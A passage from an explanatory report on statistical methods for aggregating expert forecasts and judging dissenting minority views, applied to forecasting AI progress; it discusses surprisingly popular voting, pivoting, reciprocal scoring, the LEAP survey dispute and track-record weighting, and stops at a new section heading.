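The guarantee applies to a very large crowd of honest people who share the same background knowledge, have evidence that is independent given the truth, and know how the vote would split if each answer were true. For questions with more than two answers, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, add the condition that people whose evidence points to an answer must give it a higher probability than other people do. If the crowd's evidence as a whole is misleading, the method returns the wrong answer, because that is the one the evidence best supports.

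Some departures from these ideals do little harm. Respondents can predict the vote in whichever world they think likelier, and the true answer still gets more votes than predicted. People who find the second question too hard and guess an even split only pull the result towards the majority, but that can change the outcome. In the example with 65% and 75%, if 40% of the crowd had guessed an even split, the average estimate would have dropped to 65% and the minority would no longer have won.

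Dishonesty is harder to deal with. A respondent who wants an answer to win can predict a low vote for it. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, note that the original method ignores such motives, and they design a two-option version in which no group of voters can gain by lying together. This version requires everyone to know what share of the voters would prefer each option whatever the facts. That would be hard to establish for a panel that includes employees of AI companies and campaigners against them.

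The method's most important assumption for judging minority views is that more people will choose an answer if it is true than if it is false. Suppose 10% of people say that the Moon landings were faked, but respondents predicted on average that only 5% would say so. The method would then select that answer as correct. But about the same number of people would believe the landings were faked whether or not they were, and respondents just underestimated that number. Belief in imminent superintelligence, or in an imminent collapse of AI progress, could also be surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

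### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues ran seven studies with 490 items in total. Three groups of students and others at MIT and Princeton answered the same 50 questions about whether an American state's most populous city is its capital. In another study, 39 online workers answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether photographed skin lesions were benign or malignant. A group of art professionals and a group of MIT graduate students judged whether each of 90 twentieth-century artworks was worth more than $30,000.

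Across all the items, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. On the items where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though the last difference could easily be chance. Compared with the majority answer, it reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia. On most trivia questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which left the method little room to overturn a majority.

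The choice of questions also improved the method's results. Asking whether each state's largest city is its capital invites the same mistake 50 times, and the researchers selected the trivia questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot. When the majority is usually right, as on an ordinary set of questions, the method has fewer errors to correct. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, the majority was right 86% of the time, and a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents would have detected the method's advantage only 40% of the time.

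The artworks come closest to a forecasting problem, because the professionals mostly had to estimate the price of works they did not know. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had already allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted the same fact once per person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. A panel asked about an unprecedented event could make the same mistake if everyone starts by assuming that such events are very rare.

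Hosseini and colleagues extended the method to rankings. They asked 720 online workers to rank countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price, and asked some of them to predict the others' answers. Combining the answers with the predictions gave more accurate rankings than the usual voting rules, even where the answers and the predictions were each no better than random guesses.

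In all these studies the answer already existed, and for many of the questions some respondents probably knew it. Respondents can't already know the outcome of a future event. Rutchick and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the method on football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. When they applied it to people whose expertise they had measured, they found only a slight advantage over other ways of combining predictions.

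### Pivoting: a version for probabilities

Most AI forecasters give a probability or a date, not a yes or no. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) describes pivoting, a method for combining such numerical forecasts. Each person gives a forecast and guesses the average forecast of everyone else. The method then moves the panel's average forecast away from its average guess. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) sets out the model behind this method.

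Everyone on the panel has the same public evidence, which by itself supports a forecast s. A fraction p of them also have private evidence, different for each person, to which they give a weight w. With a large panel, the private evidence averages out to the correct figure, θ. The average forecast f covers only part of the distance from s to θ, because some people have no private evidence and the rest give it only partial weight. If k stands for p times w, then

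f = s + k(θ − s).

The average guess about others, g, lags further behind. People without private evidence guess s. People with it expect the others' evidence to point the same way, but less strongly than their own. The result is

g = s + k²(θ − s).

Eliminating s from the two equations gives

θ = f + (f − g) / k.

So the correct figure lies on the opposite side of the average forecast from the average guess. Nobody outside the panel knows k, but it can't exceed 1, so the correction should be at least f − g. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" applies this minimum correction, which gives 2f − g.

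If a panel's mean forecast is 12% and its members' mean guess of the others' forecasts is 8%, the minimal pivot gives 2 × 12% − 8% = 16%. The right answer is 20% if k is a half and 28% if k is a quarter. The formula is therefore a much better guide to the direction of the correction than to its size.

Rilling recommends doubling the correction, to 3f − 2g, and calls this the neutral pivot. For the same panel it gives 20%. Rilling argues that, within the model, doubling never makes the forecast less accurate than leaving it unadjusted. If k is 1, the correct figure is 16%, and the neutral pivot misses by four points, as does the unadjusted 12%. For any smaller k, the neutral pivot is closer than the unadjusted figure. Rilling also calculates a 94% chance that the neutral pivot beats the minimal one in a large crowd, but this assumes that all values of p and w are equally likely, an assumption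 chosen for convenience and not based on evidence from real panels.

Pivoting can equally amplify sceptical views. If the panel's mean were 12% but its members had expected the others to average 20%, the minimal pivot would be 4%. The neutral pivot would be −4%, which the user would have to raise to zero.

Rilling tested both pivots on twelve existing sets of judgements. Five of them show the pattern. The figures are typical errors in percentage points.

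| Question set | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, informed people have different evidence | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Biased coins, informed people have the same evidence | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Trivia, third of five difficulty levels | 42.8 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 43.4 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| College basketball, round of 16 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 42.3 |

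The neutral pivot beat the simple average on all twelve sets, but the gains were smallest on the basketball games, the only real forecasts among them. Squaring the errors gives Brier scores, which improved only from about 0.188 to 0.186 on the 96 games in the round of 64. The gain was larger on the 24 games in the round of 16, from 0.190 to 0.179, but it was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Basketball fans read the same league tables and injury reports, and presumably few of them know much that the others don't.

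The case in the second row of the table may be the closest to AI forecasting. Staff at one AI company who have all used the same unreleased model share one piece of private evidence, however many of them join a panel. Rilling's no-harm proof does not cover the second-row case, where doubling the correction brought no further gain.

Pivoting may also be weakest on improbable events. In the coin experiments, people's forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts both drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Palley and Soll report that the minimal pivot therefore helped most with nearly fair coins and least with coins that almost always landed the same way. Extremizing is supposed to help most in those lopsided cases.

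### Finding the informed minority

Meta-predictions can also show which members of a panel know more. In the pivoting model, people with only public evidence expect the others to agree with them exactly, while people with private evidence expect the others' forecasts to have moved less than their own. A wide gap between someone's own forecast and their guess about others is therefore a sign of expertise. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) presents an algorithm for probability forecasts when nobody's past performance is known. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) addresses the same problem for one-off questions, where a crowd may be biased and its members may differ greatly in expertise.

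A committed crank expects to be outnumbered, as does an expert with a minority view, so both show the same gap between their own forecast and the one they predict others will give. This can't happen in the model, where people deviate from the public view only when they have evidence, but real panels include people who deviate because of error or a wish to be noticed.

These methods also give little extra weight to a dissenter whose view is already well known. Take the earlier panel of nine people at 1% and one at 50%, whose mean is 5.9%. If the nine have no idea that anyone disagrees, and the dissenter knows what they think, all ten guess 1% for the others. The minimal pivot is then 10.8% and the neutral pivot 15.7%. If everyone knows about the dissenter and guesses correctly, the average guess equals the average forecast, and pivoting changes nothing. In the model, a view that everybody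 anticipates is public evidence that everybody has already taken into account. In AI forecasting that is often false. Many forecasters know Kokotajlo's early dates and his reasons for them and still disagree, so a panel could correctly anticipate his forecast, and pivoting would then give it no extra weight, whether or not it was right.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock use meta-predictions for a different purpose. They address questions that can't be scored against an outcome, either because the outcome is too far off or because the question asks what would have happened under another policy. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Their method gives the same question to two groups of skilled forecasters and pays the members of each group for predicting the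 other group's median.

The case for paying forecasters to predict another group's median accurately depends on what each group expects of the other. A forecaster who thinks the other group is able and conscientious should expect its median to be close to what a careful reading of the evidence supports, so the best way to predict that median is to read the evidence carefully. The payment arrives within weeks and gives forecasters a reason to work on a question they might otherwise answer without much thought.

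An obvious objection to scoring forecasters against another group's median is that it gives a correct dissenter no reward. Imagine a forecaster who believes the risk of some catastrophe is 20% and expects the other group's median to be 3%. Under the Brier score, stating 3% would worsen the forecaster's expected score by 0.17², or about 0.029. If the organisers instead score the squared distance from the other group's median, stating 20% worsens the expected score by the same amount, so the forecaster is penalised for reporting what they believe. The same applies to a forecaster who thinks the risk is far lower than everyone else does.

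The objection is weaker if others could find the dissenter's reasons too. Suppose this forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the other group will find the same argument and also settle on 20%. The best answer under squared error is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3%, or 9.8%. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives forecasters a reason to use evidence that other people are likely to find, but not evidence that only they have. To capture that evidence too, the organisers would need to collect each person's own belief separately.

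Pivoting moves the estimate away from what forecasters expect others to say, while reciprocal scoring draws their answers toward it. Suppose a panel's mean forecast is 12% and its mean guess about others' forecasts is 8%. The two pivots would raise the estimate to 16% or 20%. If the panel's members were paid only for predicting similar people's forecasts, they would presumably answer with something near 8%.

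### The dispute over the LEAP scenarios

An early survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer. The survey asked panelists what percentage of LEAP members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

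The institute's November 2025 report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Two critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The size of the discrepancy depends on how reliable each expert expects the panel to be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%, of panelists to choose "rapid". Under the same assumptions, an expert who expects 23% of panelists to choose it gives rapid progress only about a 5% chance. The expected share equals the probability only when the panel's expected errors cancel out. The simplest case is a panel that is certain to be unanimous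 and right.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, for which the best answer is the average expected share. Under absolute error, the expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Few people would work all this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question.

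The institute's researchers first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, arguing that the question relied on a crowd's later judgement, as reciprocal scoring does. By early December they had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. They also agreed to state that panelists were choosing the best match of three scenarios. In response to a separate complaint that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, they said that "best match" also covers slower futures and that other panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

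They still defended this form of the question because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a count of the panel's votes gives the institute something definite to score. Karger, who works at the institute, added that even if a stubborn panelist would say "rapid" whatever happened, it is useful to learn what that person expects the others to say. He also noted that this was one of 18 questions, and that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

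The critics were right about the wording, and the correction cannot recover what the respondents meant. Some probably gave a probability and others a share, so the 23% is an average of answers to different questions. The figure also hides minority views, because someone who is confident of slow progress but expects the panel to vote at random would give much the same answer as someone who thinks all three outcomes equally likely and trusts the panel completely. The later AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities by asking for the probability that most of the panel will agree, but readers must still infer each person's own view of the event.

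One critic suggested asking panelists for the probability of each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it came. The institute could score the last two answers, and the first would let readers see how far each panelist's own view differs from what that panelist expects of the group. Pivoting would also require asking panelists what probabilities they think the others are stating now, since a guess about votes in 2030 also depends on what they expect to happen before then.

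## How to compare track records, and what archives outside AI show

A dissenter's past forecasts, if compared fairly with the consensus, are better evidence than guesses about what other people will say. Few AI forecasts have resolved, so most of what researchers know about dissenters' records comes from economics, geopolitics and risk analysis, which have much larger archives.

### Rules for a fair comparison

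A fair comparison of track records requires forecasts on the same questions at the same time, because some questions are easier than others and later forecasters have more information. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive from the Good Judgment Project, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The paper compares each forecast with the median of the eleven forecasts that other people had made just before it. The forecast and the median are for the same question at nearly the same time, so subtracting one Brier score from the other removes most of the effect of difficulty and timing.

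Of 55,463 forecasts, 43% beat that median, 48% did worse and the rest tied. The average forecast was 0.04 worse than the median. Single wins over the crowd are therefore common, and a forecaster who advertises only wins can cite many of them.

For the same reason, whoever runs the comparison has to decide who belongs to the minority before anyone knows the outcomes. Otherwise, people tend to define the minority as whoever turned out to be right. They could list everyone whose January forecast is at least 15 percentage points above the median, make a second list of everyone at least 15 points below it, and leave both lists unchanged. If a listed forecaster skips a question, filling the gap with the consensus gives them neither credit nor blame.

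The comparison should also test whether mixing the minority forecast into the consensus lowers the error. For any past record, the weight on the minority that gives the best Brier score is

w = Σ(o − c)(m − c) / Σ(m − c)²,

where c is the consensus, m the minority forecast and o the outcome (1 or 0), and the sums run over all the questions. This is the Bates and Granger weight in a form that anyone can calculate from a record. It is positive when outcomes tend to fall on the minority's side of the consensus. In the earlier example, where the consensus said 40% and 20% and the dissenter said 90% and 70%, it comes to (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.50, or 40%.

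Adding a minority forecast to the consensus can't increase the error on past questions if the minority forecast's weight is chosen to minimize that error, because the weight could be zero. A fair test therefore uses one set of questions to choose the weight and a later set to measure the error.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the majority gives a 10% chance to each of a series of unrelated events, a minority gives each a 30% chance, and the minority is right. Every event that happens multiplies the odds in the minority's favour by 0.3/0.1, or 3. Every event that fails to happen multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The logarithm of each multiplier is the difference between the two log scores on that question, and its average is

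0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154.

For someone who starts with no preference between the two groups, odds of 20 to 1 require a total lead of ln 20, which is 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.154 gives about 20 questions. The same calculation works for other pairs of forecasts:

| Correct forecast | Rival forecast | Average lead per question | Questions for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
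| 30% | 10% | 0.154 | about 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.116 | about 26 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.044 | about 67 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.014 | about 210 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0067 | about 440 |

The third row is the most relevant to whether a minority adds information. If the majority forecasts 10%, the minority forecasts 30% and the true probability is 20%, the average of the two forecasts is exactly right. But showing that this average beats the majority forecast takes more than three times as many questions as in the first row.

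These are averages, and luck matters a great deal with so few questions. In the first row, the minority should expect 6 of the 20 events to happen, which would give odds of about 22 to 1 in its favour. With 8 events the odds would be about 320 to 1, and with 4 they would be only 1.5 to 1. Even if the minority's forecasts are exactly right, there is a 24% chance that 4 or fewer events happen, leaving little or no evidence in its favour after 20 questions. A sceptic who initially thinks the majority is ten times more likely to be right would need about 35 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the minority.

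Track records are harder to compare on rare events because nearly all the evidence comes from the few that happen. If one forecaster correctly gives each event a 1% chance and a rival gives 0.1%, each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 10, while each one that doesn't shifts them by less than 1% towards the rival. Over 213 questions, there is a 12% chance that none of the events happens, which would leave odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the rival.

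### Questions that share one surprise

The calculation assumes that the events are unrelated, but AI benchmark questions are closely related. If a new training method works well, scores in mathematics, coding and science may all rise within months. Forecasters who expected fast progress then beat the consensus on all of those questions at once.

Twenty benchmark questions might all resolve "yes" if general progress is fast and all resolve "no" if it is slow. One forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance and another gives it 10%. If progress is fast, the correct odds in favour of the first forecaster are 3 to 1, because all 20 answers depend on the same outcome. Treating the questions as independent multiplies by 3 for each one and gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1. If progress is slow, the correct odds in favour of the second forecaster are 1.3 to 1, and the same mistake gives about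 150 to 1.

Real benchmarks are less tightly linked than that. If the forecasters' relative scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are as informative about the average score as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 20 questions count as 3. A hundred questions count as about 3.3, and no number of questions can ever count for more than 1/ρ, which is also 3.3. Asking about more benchmarks in the same year therefore soon stops helping. Questions about later years help more, as do questions about matters that depend less on general progress, such as regulation.

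The same caution applies when different methods agree. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They treat this consistency as strengthening the signal, but add that all the methods have serious limitations. People who answer surveys, trade in markets and build models all react to the same new AI systems, so their agreement is probably much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

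### Why calling a rare event is weak evidence

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the best-known study of dissenters' records, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes the survey Denrell and Fang used, in which about 50 economists forecast growth, unemployment, inflation and similar figures every six months. Denrell and Fang took the rounds from July 2002 to July 2005 and called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. They then compared how often each economist had foreseen extreme outcomes with that economist's accuracy across all forecasts.

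In a survey of economists' forecasts, those who were better at calling extremes had worse records overall. The economist with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst record of all, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey after raising his growth and inflation forecasts for 2005, partly because a maker of $250 jeans had told him it couldn't keep up with demand. He had come 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

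This can happen in a simple invented model. An outcome varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees the outcome plus a random error with the same standard deviation. Half the variation in what they see is error, so a careful forecaster predicts a departure from the average half as large as the one they see. An over-reactor predicts the full departure. The typical forecast error is then 0.71 for the careful forecaster and 1 for the over-reactor.

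A forecast counts as an extreme call here if it is more than 2 above the average. The over-reactor correctly calls 64% of the outcomes that are that high, and the careful forecaster only 6%. If the two types are equally common, someone who has just called such an outcome correctly is about ten times as likely to be an over-reactor as a careful forecaster. Judging by correct calls alone therefore favors the over-reactor, even though only 18% of the over-reactor's extreme calls come true, compared with 61% of the careful forecaster's.

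A critical review on the investors' blog Daily Speculations objects that three years of data is very little, and that the 0.53 correlation between extreme hits and average error is partly built into the measure. The first objection is strong. Fifty economists who forecast the same few figures in the same three years all faced the same surprises, so there were far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The second is weaker. People who make many extreme forecasts do tend to have both more hits and larger errors, but that is the mechanism Denrell and Fang propose, and each hit lowers the forecaster's average error.

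Stock market data show a similar pattern. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* reports that survey respondents whose forecasts vary more make larger errors.

Keohane applies the lesson to Nouriel Roubini, an economist who warned in 2006 of a housing collapse and a deep recession. In 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600. Oil ended the year just under $80 and the index above 1,115. But Keohane picked those misses in hindsight, just as Roubini's admirers picked the hit, so we can't judge his overall record from either.

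Denrell goes further and says that bold successes "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". His data can't support that for every dissenter, and a forecaster with a poor record can still add information. In the model above, suppose the consensus reflects no new evidence and is always the long-run average. Its typical error is 1, the same as the over-reactor's. Averaging the two forecasts lowers the error to 0.71, because the over-reactor has real evidence but overstates it, and averaging corrects this to exactly the careful forecaster's forecast.

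In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) find that individual professional forecasters of economic and financial figures typically over-react to their own news, while the consensus under-reacts to the news that forecasters receive on average. So a dissenting forecast may point in the right direction but be too far from the consensus, in which case a reader should move towards it but stop well short.

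How much weight a dissenter with a poor track record deserves depends on whether their errors resemble everyone else's. The worst forecaster in Denrell and Fang's data made errors 2.4 times as large as the others'. By the Bates and Granger condition, such a forecaster deserves positive weight only if the correlation between their errors and the consensus's is below roughly 0.4. The true limit is probably lower, because a consensus is usually more accurate than its average member.

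### Forecasters who exaggerate on purpose

Some forecasters depart from the consensus because they benefit from doing so. Suppose ten economists all know that there is a 20% chance of a recession, and the press will divide its attention equally among those who turn out to be right. If all ten predict no recession, each has an 80% chance of getting a tenth of the attention, for an expected share of 8%. One who switches can expect 20%. Once two of them predict a recession, everyone can expect 10% and nobody gains by switching, so two of the ten forecast a recession without any private evidence for it.

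Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, develop this idea into a model. Their forecasters all have the same information, but some of their customers go to whoever did best last time. In equilibrium, the spread of published forecasts matches the true probabilities of the different outcomes. A version in which employers value publicity to different degrees predicts that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will deviate most from the consensus. Twenty years of forecasts for American economic growth fitted this prediction. The consensus beat nearly every forecaster, yet many regularly departed from it by substantial amounts, which varied with the industry they worked in.

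In this example, the share of dissenters equals the probability of a recession, even though the two dissenters know nothing that the other eight forecasters don't. The median of the ten forecasts is "no recession", so publishing only the median would leave out that probability.

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, finds that as economists become older and more established, their forecasts become more radical and significantly less accurate. One explanation is that an established forecaster's reputation can survive a bad miss more easily than a beginner's can.

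That result comes from a survey in *Business Week* magazine. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeats the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and contradicts the result. The paper suggests that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both findings. The most likely difference is publicity, since the Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast, so forecasters have no reason to show off. If that is the explanation, anonymous dissenters deserve somewhat more attention than famous ones with the same record.

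Incentives can also pull forecasts towards the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare two theories of strategic forecasting in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. In a winner-take-all contest for accuracy, forecasts end up too far apart. Forecasters who instead want clients to think them well informed have a reason to shade their forecasts towards what everyone expected beforehand, if clients take the forecasts at face value. Clients judge forecasters by how close their evidence seems to have been to the outcome, and the outcome will probably be less extreme than the evidence.

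Either pressure could affect people who forecast AI, so the gap between a minority forecast and the consensus could be larger or smaller than the real difference in belief.

Dissenters may also be slow to give up a failed view. Beshears and Milkman studied analysts who forecast companies' earnings. They found that analysts whose quarterly forecasts were far from the consensus and proved wrong adjusted their full-year forecasts by less than analysts near the consensus did. This stubbornness reduced accuracy on average, so it probably didn't come from superior private information. The analysts also seemed to have no financial reason for it. Anyone weighing a dissenter's record should therefore consider how the dissenter responded to misses as well as how many there were.

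### Whether skill lasts

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy makes sense only if that accuracy is largely skill. The Good Judgment Project offers the best evidence that much of it is. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Philip Tetlock's account of the project gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of the superforecasters kept that status the following year. At that correlation, someone who finishes two standard deviations above the average can expect to finish about 1.3 above it the next time, losing roughly a third of their lead.

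Doug Lorch, the best individual forecaster in the second year, scored 0.14, while giving every option equal odds would have scored 0.53. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports these figures using an older version of the Brier score, which gives scores twice as large on yes-or-no questions. Lorch was picked from a large field after the outcomes were known, so some of his score was presumably luck. The persistence of scores from year to year is much stronger evidence of skill.

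Karvetski and colleagues find an even higher correlation, averaging 0.70 across three pairs of seasons. But their measure multiplies accuracy by the share of questions a person answered. Someone who answers most questions every season will score fairly consistently even if their accuracy varies, so the 0.70 partly reflects diligence. The project also trained some forecasters and put some in teams, and a good forecaster who joins a strong team may improve for reasons largely unrelated to individual talent.

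This kind of persistence is also about accuracy in general, which a forecaster can have without adding anything to the consensus.

### Turning records into weights

The simplest way to use track records is to keep the best few forecasters and drop the rest. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick call this smaller group a select crowd. They ranked people by a sign of ability, such as accuracy on several recent questions, and averaged the answers of the top five. In simulations and 90 archival data sets, this average was accurate across a wide range of conditions. Relying on the single best person did badly in some of those conditions, as did averaging everyone.

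Dropping most of a crowd also means that fewer errors cancel out. If 50 equally skilled people make independent errors, the average of five has a typical error 3.2 times that of the average of all 50. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is only about 8% larger, because most of the error is shared and averaging can't remove it. AI forecasters read much of the same evidence, so averaging only a few good ones would lose little accuracy, but identifying them is a harder problem.

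Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each geopolitical question and kept only the 10 or 20 from the people with the best past accuracy. This clearly improved the mean. The median was more accurate to begin with and harder to improve, since it already limited the influence of bad outliers. So part of the gain from selecting good forecasters comes from removing bad ones, which a robust average such as the median can do without track records.

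Roger Cooke's method, developed for risk analysis, weights experts by their answers to test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the true answers, but the organisers do or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The expert's weight is the product of a calibration score, which measures how well the true values fit the stated ranges, and an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration is too poor can get a weight of zero.

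The calibration score penalizes overconfidence heavily. With ten test questions, an expert whose ranges contain every true value, with half the values above the middle estimate, scores 0.55. If four values fall outside the ranges, split evenly between too high and too low, the score drops to 0.10. With six outside, it is about 0.002. An overconfident dissenter therefore loses nearly all influence after six misses. A well-calibrated dissenter with narrow ranges can outweigh the rest of the panel.

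Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 professional studies. When they set and tested the weights on the same questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. When they set the weights on about 80% of the test questions and scored the rest, performance weights did better in 26, still far more than chance would produce. But on the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panels were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower. Robert Clemen had argued in 2008 that earlier tests on held-out questions showed no clear advantage for performance weights. Suitable test questions are also hard to find for AI, because an expert who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be badly calibrated on AGI in 2040.

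Neither method directly rewards a forecaster for knowing what others don't. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), David Budescu and Eva Chen designed one that does. They score each person's contribution by how much worse the crowd's forecast is without that person. They then drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest by their contributions.

The earlier two-question example shows the difference, if the dissenter is now one of ten people and the other nine all give the consensus forecast:

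| | The other nine | Dissenter | Brier score without the dissenter | Brier score with the dissenter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A (happened) | 40% | 90% | 0.360 | 0.303 | +0.058 |
| Question B (did not happen) | 20% | 70% | 0.040 | 0.063 | −0.023 |

The dissenter's Brier score is 0.25 and everyone else's is 0.20, so a method based on accuracy would give the dissenter the lowest weight on the panel. But the dissenter's average contribution is about +0.018, while someone who always repeats the crowd's forecast contributes zero, so Budescu and Chen's method would give the dissenter the highest weight.

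Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. It beat both the plain average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They got similar results with economic forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. In a third study, they traced the gains to people who consistently outperformed the crowd. Of the evidence in these archives, this comes closest to showing directly that some members of a crowd know things that its average loses. However, people can also contribute by being slightly better than average on many questions, without ever dissenting strongly.

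Contribution scores are very noisy for dissenters. Suppose nine people correctly give each event a 20% chance and a tenth always says 70% for no good reason. On average the tenth person makes the crowd's Brier score worse by only 0.0025, because one forecast in ten doesn't move the mean far. Each event that happens raises their contribution score by 0.078, and each that doesn't lowers it by 0.023. After 20 questions they have a 37% chance of a positive total, which requires five or more events to happen. Their own Brier score would almost certainly show that they forecast poorly. It would therefore be sensible to look at both measures and to give a dissenter with a short record only modest weight.

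### Written reasons in place of a record

Most AI forecasters have no record long enough for any of these methods, but many explain their reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues tested whether the explanations can help. They had a language model check each written reason for 60 patterns, such as the use of statistics, oversimplification, extreme confidence and a mismatch between the reason and the stated probability. A statistical model then turned the results into one score, which they compared with past accuracy as a guide to how people would do in the next season:

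| Guide | Correlation with the accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Quality of written reasons | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Length of written reasons | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A track record is therefore a better basis for judging a forecaster than an explanation, though an explanation is a reasonable substitute. Explanations are slightly better than track records for judging a single forecast, but both are weak guides. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because an event correctly given a 10% chance will still happen one time in ten and make the forecast look bad.

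The score was much more useful for identifying bad reasoning than for identifying the best. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by the quality of their reasons, the lowest group was worse than the crowd's median by 0.13 and the third lowest by only 0.04. Above the third group, better reasons brought little gain. Selecting individual forecasts by the quality of their reasons barely improved the aggregate, especially when the aggregate was a median. Selecting people by the average quality of their reasons over a season worked better.

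A reader could therefore use this approach to set aside dissenters who reason badly, but shouldn't expect it to identify the one who is right. The selection test also ranked all forecasters together, so its gains could have come from dropping careless forecasters near the consensus as easily as from keeping good ones far from it.

Human readers in the tournament were worse than the language model at judging a forecast's accuracy from the written reasons for it. On the 5,190 reasons that at least three people had rated for usefulness, the average rating correlated at 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the automated score. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the length of the reasons, although forecasts with longer reasons were no more accurate. In a separate, more recent set of forecasts, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the automated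 score did, but they were still much worse at predicting which forecasters were accurate. Several of the best-known minority forecasts about AI come with very long written arguments, and readers may find them more convincing for that reason alone.

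## Contests and expert panels on AI progress with known outcomes

Several contests and expert panels have asked about AI progress, and the answers to some of their questions are now known. Most of these questions concern benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare AI systems. Although the same few large surprises affected many of the questions, they are the most direct test of whether people who expected faster or slower progress than their group had information that the group's median left out.

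### Early contests on benchmark scores

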